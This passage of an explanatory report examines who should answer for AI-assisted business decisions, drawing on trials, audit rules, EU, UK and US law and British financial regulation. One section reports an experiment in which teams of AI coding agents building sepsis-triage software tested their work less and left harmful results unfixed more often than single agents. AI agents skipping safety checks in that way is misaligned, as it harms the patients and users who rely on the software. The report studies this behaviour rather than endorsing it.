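A person who expects to answer for a bad result may choose whatever is easiest to defend. Suppose the supplier move has an 80% chance of saving the company €10 million and a 20% chance of losing it €15 million, for an average gain of €5 million. Berg gets a €20,000 bonus if the move works, but if it fails she loses her job, which would cost her €200,000. On average she loses €24,000 by approving it, so she has a personal reason to reject a good proposal.

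The usual reply is to judge how she decided instead of how things turned out. If she decided carefully, and reviewers wrongly blame her after only one failure in ten, she gains €12,000 on average by approving the move. With these numbers, her interests match the company's as long as reviewers wrongly blame her for fewer than 40% of failures. She also has to believe, before she decides, that reviewers will judge her fairly, and seeing one colleague dismissed for a reasonable decision could undo years of assurances.

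Reviewers will find it hard to ignore a result they already know. When the manufacturer reviews a sample of its past decisions, it could give reviewers the evidence, the challenge and the reasons, but withhold the result until they have judged the decision.

Berg might also follow the AI ranking to protect herself. The recruiting director quoted earlier felt that only a departure from the system's recommendation needed defending. The lending experiments suggest this may be poor protection, since people put more blame on a human who worked with AI. But her decision depends on what she expects, and a cautious executive may well expect "the system ranked it first" to sound convincing. A reviewer can weaken this incentive by asking for her reasons whether or not she followed the ranking.

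### When a failure has many causes

If deliveries from the new supplier fail in the third year, the causes might include the rule that excluded younger firms, the analyst's omission, a change in exchange rates and Berg's approval. *Rethinking Responsibility in the Digital Age* (De Vaujany, Leclercq-Vandelannoitte and colleagues, 2025) argues that the traditional idea of responsibility fits such cases badly, because it assumes that actions lead directly to results, that the two are close together in time and place, and that somebody's conscious intention connects them. The paper gives the example of a sudden market crash set off by trading algorithms, which can wipe out billions of dollars without anyone being able to tell who or what caused it.

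Two of the researchers develop the practical side in *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Boeing dismissed its chief executive after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, but the quality problems continued, and in 2024 a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight. The article recommends "narrative responsibility", in which staff from across an organisation work out together how a failure developed, including which warnings people ignored or never voiced.

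Such an account can reveal causes that a search for a culprit would miss. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate images in 2024, the company published an explanation of the technical faults. The article says a fuller account would also have examined the pressure to release the product quickly. It cites airlines that convene panels after automation failures to look for lessons instead of culprits. It says this has improved safety, but gives no figures.

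A story about everyone's contribution could let the most powerful people escape responsibility. The article warns that the process can obscure accountability, especially when leaders control the story.

The Boeing case shows that removing one person may fix very little, not that nobody should be held accountable. Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal already rejects the idea that a named owner is to blame for a whole institution's failure, and Berg can explain her decision to the board without having caused everything that went wrong. It is harder to get honest evidence, because the analyst may not admit to leaving out the subcontractor if the admission could end their career. The manufacturer could appoint someone independent to lead the investigation, and promise not to punish people for honest mistakes they report, while the board questions Berg separately.

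### Vetoes that protect other people

The person named as responsible for a decision may have good incentives and a fair hearing and still be wrong. If nobody else can stop the decision, customers and workers lose a protection against that person's mistakes.

American history has an early example of this trade-off. Naumov and Tao describe how, in most of the colonies, an elected assembly, a governor and the king could each block a law, as in the three-approver chain. The first complaint against the king in the Declaration of Independence was that he had refused his assent to necessary laws. The Articles of Confederation then let Congress legislate without any veto, which removed the diffusion of responsibility but gave Congress unlimited power. The Constitution brought back some of that diffusion by adding a veto that Congress can override.

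A company that makes one person responsible may miss more of the AI system's errors, as the earlier example of three careful reviewers shows. When each reviewer had a veto, the three together missed about 6% of errors but rejected 14% of sound recommendations. If they only advise Berg, and she accepts 80% of their correct objections and 30% of their mistaken ones, she misses 25% of errors, about four times as many, but rejects only 4% of sound recommendations. If the AI system is right 90% of the time, the share of right decisions still rises from 86.5% to 93.6%.

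A single decision-maker therefore does better if all mistakes are equally bad. On these assumptions, the vetoes become worth keeping once a wrong approval is more than about five times as bad as a wrong refusal. Releasing a dangerous product meets that condition and an irreversible factory move might, but changing a packaging supplier probably doesn't. The result also depends heavily on how well Berg can tell good objections from bad ones, which nobody has measured.

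Rosenbacke and colleagues want to keep some vetoes too. They cite rocket launches, in which the launch team asks every station and a single "no-go" stops the countdown. In Naumov and Tao's terms, many people are responsible for a successful launch, since the person at each station could have prevented it.

The two ideas are compatible because the theorem is about power, whereas accountability is a duty that an organisation can assign. The manufacturer can let its head of legal affairs block an unlawful contract and still require Berg to explain any contract that goes ahead. The head of legal affairs would have to explain any veto, which also closes the gap that the three-approver chain leaves when somebody rejects a proposal early. The board would question Berg first about a contract that went ahead, but it could also ask the head of legal affairs why they didn't object.

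### One person to answer, several to check

One person can be responsible for a decision while several people check the AI system's work. People easily confuse being responsible with doing all the checking. In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, a discussion among software architects and researchers, one participant said that nobody should ever claim "the AI did it", because "it was my task to check it". Another, speaking as a lawyer, wanted one human "who is accountable and who I can punish". That demand can be met even if other people did some of the checking.

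If Berg checked alone and caught 60% of errors, she would miss 40%, compared with 25% in the example where three reviewers advised her. She would also bring only one kind of expertise, and might miss a problem in the contract that only a lawyer would recognise. The manufacturer can name Berg as the person responsible and still keep other people's reviews. An engineer can measure the new plant's capacity, finance can examine the subcontractor's accounts, and both can report their findings before they see hers.

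Each of them would answer for their own check. Berg would answer for whether the checks covered the facts that mattered, whether the people doing them were competent and had enough time, and what she did with their findings. If the engineer made an error that Berg had no reason to suspect, she would still have to explain to the board how it affected the decision, but she wouldn't deserve the blame for it. This is fair only if she could choose the engineer, read the full report and delay the move until she was satisfied with it.

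## Does naming a responsible person improve the checking?

Making Anna Berg responsible for the supplier decision will help catch more of the AI system's errors only if expecting to answer for the result makes her check more carefully or get others to. In the most direct test with a recent AI system, doctors who read that they bore full responsibility for their diagnoses were no more accurate than doctors who read nothing about responsibility. Doctors who got reminders when they disagreed with the AI did considerably better.

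### A trial with 96 doctors

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, recruited 105 licensed hospital doctors through an online platform and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 24 in each of four groups. Each doctor worked through ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination, five easy and five difficult. For each case, the doctor gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. The doctor could revise only if the two diagnoses differed.

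The groups differed only in what they read about responsibility. One was a control. The second read that the doctor was fully responsible, and the third that the doctor and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. The fourth, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic responsibility", saw reminders about responsibility when the doctor and the AI disagreed.

| Group | Final diagnoses that were right | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
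|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Doctor fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Doctor and developers equally responsible | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminders tied to disagreement | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Each group made 240 diagnoses, so the doctors who got reminders made about 172 correct diagnoses, 30 more than the control group. The data are compatible with a true benefit of 4 to 21 percentage points. For full responsibility, the range is from 9 points worse than the control group to 10 points better, so the trial found no benefit but can't rule one out.

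The equal-responsibility group's accuracy was 9.6 points lower than the control group's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its accuracy was significantly lower than the fully responsible group's, but only just (P = .047), and this was one of six comparisons between groups. These results are weak evidence that dividing responsibility harms accuracy.

The last column of the table shows calibration, or how well confidence matched accuracy. A doctor who is 80% confident on average but gets 60% of the diagnoses right has a gap of 0.20. The gap was significantly smaller in the reminder group than in the control group, and significantly larger in the equal-responsibility group. Doctors in the equal-responsibility group got about half their diagnoses right, so their gap of 0.383 probably means they were nearly 90% confident on average. That confidence would give them little reason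 to order another test, even when the diagnosis was wrong.

Liu and Wu's definition could also mean that they compared confidence with the result case by case, but this is unlikely. Doctors who got reminders were wrong 28% of the time. Even if they had been certain of every right answer, their confidence in the wrong ones would have to average less than 15% to produce a case-by-case gap of 0.040.

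All four groups were about equally accurate before they saw the AI's advice. Doctors in the equal-responsibility and reminder groups then changed their diagnoses more often than the others. These two groups made changes at about the same rate, but their final accuracy differed by 22 points. The reminders therefore seem to have helped doctors tell when to change their minds, rather than making them generally more stubborn or more compliant.

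The trial reports only how often the final diagnosis was right, so some of the gain could have come from doctors accepting good advice rather than catching the AI's errors. Reminders triggered by disagreement also can't help when the person and the AI make the same mistake. If Berg already prefers the supplier that the AI system ranks first, she gets no reminder to check her choice.

### Responsibility, or just a pause?

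A reminder about responsibility also interrupts people just before they make a decision. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people whose trust in an AI system was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation. They relied on it less when it was wrong, and their decisions became more accurate, although nobody had mentioned responsibility. Liu and Wu's reminders may have worked the same way. A fifth group that saw a neutral message, such as "please check this case again", would have helped to show whether the effect came from the mention of responsibility or from the interruption.

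There are several reasons to be cautious about the trial. The doctors knew which arrangement they were working under, and the cases were written exam questions rather than real patients. After exclusions, every group had exactly 24 doctors. The simple randomisation that Liu and Wu describe would produce this only about once in a thousand tries, so the platform may have balanced the groups in some other way. Liu and Wu recorded their plan before collecting data but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. The journal's editor judged the risk of bias to be low but still advised readers to assess the claims carefully.

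Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility may have made doctors less vigilant, but they acknowledge that they didn't measure how responsible anyone felt. Their trial divided responsibility between a doctor and a distant software developer, whereas the manufacturer's head of finance shares it with nearby colleagues who might be checking the same paper. Nobody questioned the doctors afterwards. In Bovens's terms, the trial tested what people do when they read that they are responsible, not what they do when they expect a forum to question them.

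### Being told and being questioned

A study by Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), *Check the box!*, also suggests that telling people they are responsible does little by itself to improve checking. Participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some read that the system could make errors, some read that they were responsible for the decision, and some read only general information. The warning about errors made people check the applicants' details more thoroughly, but the statement about responsibility did not. People who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants.

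In the 1990s, psychologists began using simulated flights to test how accountability affects the way people use automated advice. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes students who monitored gauges with help from a computer. They knew that the gauges were always right and the computer was sometimes wrong. Six of the computer's recommendations contradicted the gauges. On average the students followed about four of these, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

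Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) tested whether accountability reduces errors from relying too much on automation. According to Kupfer and colleagues' summary, people made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This is the classic evidence that accountability makes people check machines more carefully, but it came from simulated flights with a simple warning system, a very different task from checking a board paper written by a language model.

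The result was less clear with professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied how accountable pilots were in a flight simulator and found no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This pattern emerged only in a later analysis, and it doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, because careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. Professionals may also have less room to improve, since they are already trained to see themselves as answerable for the aircraft.

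In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose automated aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. If this holds more widely, accountability may be most useful when the AI system is performing badly. Any benefit from naming Berg might therefore be hard to notice in a year when the system's rankings are good.

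The effect of accountability also depends on when people learn that they will have to explain themselves, and to whom. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, summarises an influential 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found that accountability usually improved thinking most when people knew about it before deciding and didn't know the audience's views. People who know what their audience wants can shift towards it instead of thinking harder. If the chair of the manufacturer's board has already praised the savings from the new supplier, making Berg answer to the board might give her one more reason to approve that supplier.

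More pressure doesn't always improve checking. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that raising the stakes could make people better or worse at judging when to follow AI advice, depending on the conditions. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) traces over-reliance on AI partly to badly designed incentives, which a named person can also face.

An ongoing trial separates some meanings of "accountability." In *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Dharanikota and Ilango (2026) are asking people to forecast product demand with help from an AI tool. Some participants are responsible for the tool's errors, while for others an outside analytics team is responsible. A second experiment will separate three features: who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. Each experiment will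 have about 80 people per group.

Their main measure is "weight on advice":

(final forecast − first forecast) / (AI forecast − first forecast)

Someone who first forecasts sales of 100 units, sees an AI forecast of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The researchers will also compare the forecasts with actual demand, because the weight measures only how far people move and not whether they were right to move.

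### Judging the process or the result

Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge how the owner made a decision instead of how it turned out. Many laboratory experiments support this. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, reviews research that emphasises the benefits of judging the process, and criticises its blind spots. The benefit seems to depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, by De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), reports three studies in which people made better judgements on simple tasks when they had to answer for their process rather than their results. The advantage did not extend to more complex tasks, in which the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Strategic decisions are usually complex in this way. For example, a new supplier's low price can be a sign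 of efficiency or of a firm about to fail, depending on the other evidence.

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest test, which followed 1,850 people through a ten-month forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Participants could answer up to 137 questions about real events, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The "outcome" group was scored only on accuracy. The "process" group earned points for well-reasoned explanations and for habits associated with good forecasting, such as updating their forecasts often. In the "hybrid" group, accuracy and process each counted for half.

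Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities someone gave and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 75% chance of happening, and a 25% chance of not happening, scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 if it happens. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. When forecasts were averaged within each group, the outcome group scored 0.277, the hybrid group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. The outcome group's lead over the process group grew during the tournament. Among individual forecasters the differences were smaller, and the hybrid group did about as well as the outcome group.

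Judging the process had a different advantage, which was that the resulting explanations influenced other forecasters more. Forecasters who read an explanation from the process group changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for explanations from the outcome group. The changes were equally likely to be improvements in both cases. The board and Berg's successor will also have to understand her reasons.

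Chang and colleagues also report that accountable forecasters did much better than unaccountable ones, scoring 0.282 against 0.411. They note that people were not randomly assigned to the unaccountable group, so the gap is weaker evidence for accountability in general than its size suggests. That group also received no feedback, which gave its members less chance to learn.

These results don't mean the manufacturer should judge Berg by whether the supplier move makes money. In the tournament, luck largely evened out over more than a hundred questions, and participants in the outcome group received scores about three times a month, whereas Berg will get one result after four years. But she can add short-term forecasts to her decision record, such as a 90% chance that the new plant passes its capacity test by May and a 70% chance that the first ten deliveries arrive on time. The board could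 then judge both her reasoning and a set of results. Her score would become informative only after several decisions, because each would add just a few forecasts.

### Signing an audit in one's own name

Company audits offer a real-world test of personal signatures. An accounting firm checks a company's financial statements, and one "engagement partner" leads the work. In many countries, audit reports used to carry only the firm's name. In 2005 the UK's Audit Quality Forum discussed a proposal to name the partner. *Shareholder involvement*, a paper from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, set out the proposal. The UK later required partners to sign in their own names.

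Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared UK companies before and after the partner in charge of an audit had to sign the audit report, and concluded that audits had improved. Abnormal accruals fell, for example. These are accounting adjustments to reported profit that a company's circumstances don't explain, so researchers treat them as a possible sign of manipulation. Comparisons with companies in the US and elsewhere in Europe generally supported this conclusion. Audit fees also rose significantly, so the better audits may have cost companies more. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information*, found that financial analysts had better information about UK companies after the change, partly because of better audits.

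In the Netherlands, by contrast, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues detected no substantial change in several measures of audit quality after partners had to start signing (*Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner*). The two countries have similar legal and accounting systems, so it isn't obvious why signing would improve audits in one and not the other. All these measures are indirect, since researchers can't see how carefully a partner checked the accounts.

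US regulators applied the same idea by having audit firms disclose the name of the partner responsible for each audit. They argued that this would increase accountability and therefore audit quality. *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality* summarises the firms' reply that publishing a name should change nothing, because audits are teamwork and partners already face internal controls and inspections. The firms also warned of higher costs, more legal risk and overcautious reporting. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* describes the earlier evidence from other countries as mixed.

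Naming one partner could weaken other people's checking. *What's in a Name?* models an audit firm in which one partner leads the work and another monitors it. When only the firm's name is public, both share the damage to its reputation if the audit fails. Once the lead partner's name is public, more of the damage falls on that person, so the monitoring partner has less reason to look closely. The overall effect on quality could go either way. Firms could respond by changing how they reward monitoring, regulators could inspect more, and higher fees could give both partners more to lose.

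The same thing could happen at the manufacturer. Once everyone knows that Anna Berg owns the supplier decision, Tom Reid of internal audit may feel that her mistakes are her problem. Her decision record already includes his name and his challenge, so he is accountable for that challenge.

The audit rules are a limited test of whether making one person responsible improves checking. Each audit already had a partner in charge, so the new rules made that person's name public but didn't move responsibility from a group to one person. They also covered one recurring professional task, whereas some finance rules make senior managers answer for whole areas of a firm. Unlike people making strategic decisions, auditors follow detailed standards and see many similar cases.

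### Naming a safety lead in a team of AI agents

Researchers can change who is responsible for what much more easily in a team of AI agents than in a boardroom. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a project manager divided the same tasks among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Anthropic model. The researchers tested five models and ran most arrangements about thirty times with each.

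In one software task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but doing both was impossible. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. In the other software task, the agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting views, and again they couldn't fully achieve both.

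Teams usually did worse than single agents on safety. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged across the models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, for comparison | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both | +31.8 | +8.5 |
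| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, having a safety lead largely closed the gap with single agents, although it made no difference with one of the five models. On the recommender, it hardly helped. Combining the lead with a document that set out the safety requirements was the most reliable arrangement. The group chat helped a lot with some models but not with others, and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

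Srinivasan and colleagues also told each coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. In another version, coders had to report safety concerns to the project manager, who would decide what to do. Neither version closed the gap on the sepsis task. This fits the argument that responsibility should rest with one member who also has the authority to act.

The records of the agents' work show that, on the sepsis task, teams tested the finished software less often than single agents, found fewer harmful results and tried less often to fix those they found. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that agents in a team fail to prevent harm they would have prevented alone. Naumov and Tao's theorem instead concerns who had the power to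 prevent an outcome, so it doesn't predict this result.

The experiment is only an analogy for human organisations. Agents are trained to follow instructions closely, including the instruction that one of them is the safety lead. The people who reviewed job applicants in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment were also given an instruction about responsibility, but it didn't make them check more. Agents have no careers to protect and no boss they are afraid to contradict, and nobody questions them a year later. The agents in each team were also copies of one model, whereas Berg and the head of finance have different knowledge and interests. A higher safety score meant that the software put more weight on safety than on cost. A system that treated every patient for sepsis would have scored 100%, so the score doesn't measure how well the agents balanced the two.

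The experiment suggests testing, with people, whether a named person helps more when they have both the power to change other people's work and a written statement of what they must protect.

### A trial for strategic decisions

None of this research randomly assigned groups of managers to decide with or without a single named owner. Meta's trial came closest to testing the value of naming someone, but it measured how fast reviewers worked, not how many errors they caught. The chapter on accountability in the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) calls accountability "no panacea" and argues for carefully controlled, phased field trials to check that it does more good than harm. A sensible way to test single-point responsibility would be to run an experiment with realistic practice decisions, then a trial in companies.

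In the experiment, teams of four managers would each review four proposals over several weeks. The proposals would resemble the supplier move, with an AI ranking, a one-page summary and the original evidence in a shared folder. Researchers would plant eight errors across three proposals and leave the fourth sound. Some errors would be wrong facts, such as an expired price quotation. Others would be omissions from the summary. At least one error would fall between two departments' responsibilities, where a single owner should help most.

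Half the teams would have one named owner who answers for the whole decision. In some of the teams with an owner and some of those without, each manager would answer for their own checks. Teams with neither arrangement would answer only as a group. Comparing these four kinds of team would show whether an owner adds anything once each person already expects questions about their own work. This comparison is essential because individual feedback was enough to stop people from slacking in the experiments on monitoring automation.

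Everyone would know the arrangement before starting. A panel of experienced directors would question each team without revealing its own preferences, and part of the participants' pay would depend on the panel's verdict. All teams would have the same time, evidence and power to refuse. They would also see the same neutral reminder to check again before signing, so that a pause couldn't explain any difference between teams.

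The main result would be the share of errors that teams caught. The researchers would also count the sound claims that teams disputed and the sound proposals they refused, since a nervous owner might reject everything. Halfway through one proposal, the most junior manager would receive a message casting doubt on a supplier's solvency. The researchers would time how long this warning took to reach someone who could stop the decision, to see whether naming an owner speeds up escalation.

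Such a trial would need many more people than Liu and Wu's. Suppose teams catch 50% of errors without an owner, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 60%. If every error were independent, they would need about 385 errors on each side of the comparison. But results within a team will tend to be correlated, because a careful team catches more errors than a careless one. With eight errors per team and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the number needed on each side rises by a factor of 1.7, to about 654. The trial would then need 82 teams of four with an owner and 82 without, or 656 managers in all. Finding out whether the owner's effect depends on individual accountability would take even more managers.

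If teams with a named owner caught more errors only when their managers weren't individually accountable, the manufacturer couldn't claim that naming Berg improves the checking once each executive is accountable for a specific check.

The second stage would take place in companies, because practice decisions can't reproduce the fear of losing a job or the pressure to please a chief executive. If 50 companies each made five large AI-assisted decisions a year, a two-year trial would cover 500. All the companies would eventually name an owner for each decision, but they would start in a random order, so that researchers could compare those that had started with those still waiting. The researchers would randomise companies rather than individual decisions, because executives who had owned one decision might behave differently on the next.

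Independent checkers who didn't know which arrangement a company was using would examine a random sample of the factual claims behind each approved decision and count the false ones the company had missed. This would avoid planting errors in real contracts, which would be reckless. The checks would need to continue throughout the two years, since Liu and Wu warn that people may stop noticing reminders, and the effect of being a named owner could also fade as the novelty wears off. The companies would also record short-term forecasts, the proposals they refused and how long each decision took.

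## What do laws, regulators and AI companies require?

The most detailed laws and regulations on human review protect individuals, such as someone whose loan application a bank refuses after an AI system scores it. A company's choice of a new supplier falls mostly outside these rules and under the much older law on directors' duties. The UK's rules for finance come closer to making one person responsible. AI companies have their own procedures for deciding whether to release a model.

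### What the EU AI Act asks of reviewers

The EU AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that the person overseeing one can understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse the output, and stop the system.

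Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The organisations must also monitor each system and generally keep its logs for at least six months.

These duties closely resemble the conditions for a meaningful check. Neither article mentions reviewers' time, although "support" could reasonably include it. The requirement on automation bias is modest, since the doctors in the Pakistani trial were trained in AI and still did worse when its suggestions contained errors. Neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch, so an organisation could appoint a trained reviewer with full authority and never learn that this person misses half the mistakes.

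Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. The requirement for separate verification matters because only 1% of the required double checks in the children's hospital were independent.

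Most organisations don't have to comply with the high-risk duties yet. An amendment postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but the organisation must then let them ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

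Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having an employee approve every output. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score, which estimated how likely the person was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. But according to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

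The Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when someone else "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter a contract. The judges reasoned that otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the agency would say it hadn't decided anything and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The court in effect recognized role drift in law. It looked at how much influence the score had in practice, rather than at who formally approved or refused the loan. In Gans's terms, advice can count as a decision when *r*, the probability that people follow it, is high, even if the advice is good. The court didn't say how high *r* has to be, so a bank that follows a score 80% of the time can't be certain whether the score counts as a decision.

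### Meaningful involvement in the UK and California

The UK has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about which cases count. The Act also lets organisations make more decisions without human involvement than before, provided they tell people about them and offer a human review afterwards. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

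The United States has no general federal law on human accountability for AI-assisted decisions. California's privacy regulator has adopted one of the clearest definitions of human involvement, which businesses must follow from January 2027. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets all three conditions, the business has extra duties when it makes significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, jobs or healthcare.

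Many of the approvals described earlier would fail the second part of the Californian test, because an executive who reads only the AI summary hasn't analysed the other relevant information. But businesses have a reason to claim that their reviewers pass the test, because they then avoid the extra duties. A regulator would need evidence of what reviewers did, such as how long they spent and which documents they opened.

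### Does any of this reach the supplier move?

The manufacturer's AI system ranks companies, not people. Choosing a supplier isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and Article 22 of the GDPR wouldn't normally apply either, because the GDPR protects individuals. The UK and Californian rules also protect only individuals.

Some consequences of the decision could still fall under these laws. If the manufacturer closed a workshop because of the move and used an AI system to decide which employees to dismiss, that system would be high-risk under the AI Act. From December 2027, the company would have to assign a competent person to oversee it. The Act wouldn't require anyone to oversee the AI ranking that led to the closure.

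This makes some sense, because a dismissed worker or refused borrower often has little power to challenge the organisation, whereas a company that chooses a bad supplier mainly harms itself. But strategic decisions can also harm workers, customers and whole towns, and these people may have no right to an explanation of how AI contributed.

### What directors already owe the company

The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, skill and diligence. The minimum standard is what a reasonably diligent person in the same role would know and do, and it is higher for a director with special expertise. Directors can take advice from an AI system, but they are hardly exercising independent judgement if they approve whatever it recommends.

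Directors may delegate work, but they have to supervise it. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after a trader in Singapore hid enormous losses. The High Court later disqualified several of the bank's former directors. It said that directors must know the business well enough to do their job, and that they remain responsible for the tasks they delegate. They need to know enough to notice when they should ask questions, but they don't have to understand every trade or every calculation inside an AI model.

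An Australian case dealt more directly with approval shared among several people. The directors of Centro, a shopping-centre group, approved accounts for 2007 that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They had relied on the company's managers and outside auditors, who had all missed the error. In 2011, the Federal Court found that each director had breached their duty, even though they had approved the accounts together, because each should have read the accounts and compared them with what they already knew about the debts.

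In the US, Delaware law governs many large companies. Delaware courts usually presume that directors made informed decisions in good faith, and don't second-guess decisions that turn out badly. But in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent. They had agreed to sell the company after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute oral presentation, without reading the merger agreement. The court ruled against them even though the price was well above the market price. It judged how the directors had decided, as the reviews proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues would.

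Delaware directors can also rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. The law describes such an expert as a "person", which fits a consultant better than an AI system. Directors are probably better protected if they rely on an analyst who has checked the AI system's work than if they rely on the output itself.

These duties are a weak safeguard against poor checking. Directors owe them to the company, so usually only the company, or shareholders acting on its behalf, can sue. After the Trans Union ruling, Delaware let companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness. The duties apply to every director, so making Anna Berg the owner of the supplier decision wouldn't relieve the board of its duty to supervise her.

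### Named managers in British finance

In 2013, a UK parliamentary commission concluded that top bankers had avoided accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which applied to banks from 2016 and later to insurers and most other financial firms.

A regulator has to approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out the manager's responsibilities. Banks and other large firms also keep a map showing how these responsibilities fit together, so that someone is responsible for everything important. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps.

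One case resembles the supplier move. In April 2018, the bank TSB transferred its customers to a new computer platform run by a sister company. The platform failed, and many customers lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620. The PRA found that he hadn't done enough to establish whether the sister company was ready to run the platform. An executive who accepts an AI system's assessment that a new plant is ready, without checking it, could make the same mistake.

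Unlike single-point responsibility, the regime assigns people areas of a business instead of individual decisions. If the manufacturer were a bank, Berg would answer for its operations before anyone asked the AI system for a ranking. Decisions are therefore less likely to lack an owner just because nobody thought they were important enough to need one. But one manager can answer for thousands of decisions, and one project can involve several executives and the board, as TSB's transfer did.

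When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, around 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was improving individuals' behaviour, and the PRA found that the regime had made it easier to hold people to account. But firms have a reason to give their regulator a positive answer, and the survey had no comparison group. The survey shows that the industry found the regime workable and thought it mattered, but it doesn't show that managers caught more errors. In July 2025, the government and regulators proposed changes that they hoped would eventually halve the regime's burden on firms.

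What counts as "reasonable steps" is less clear when a manager's department uses AI. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for guidance on how much assurance senior managers need, and criticised the authorities for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, disputed that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

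### Why financial regulators doubt the human in the loop

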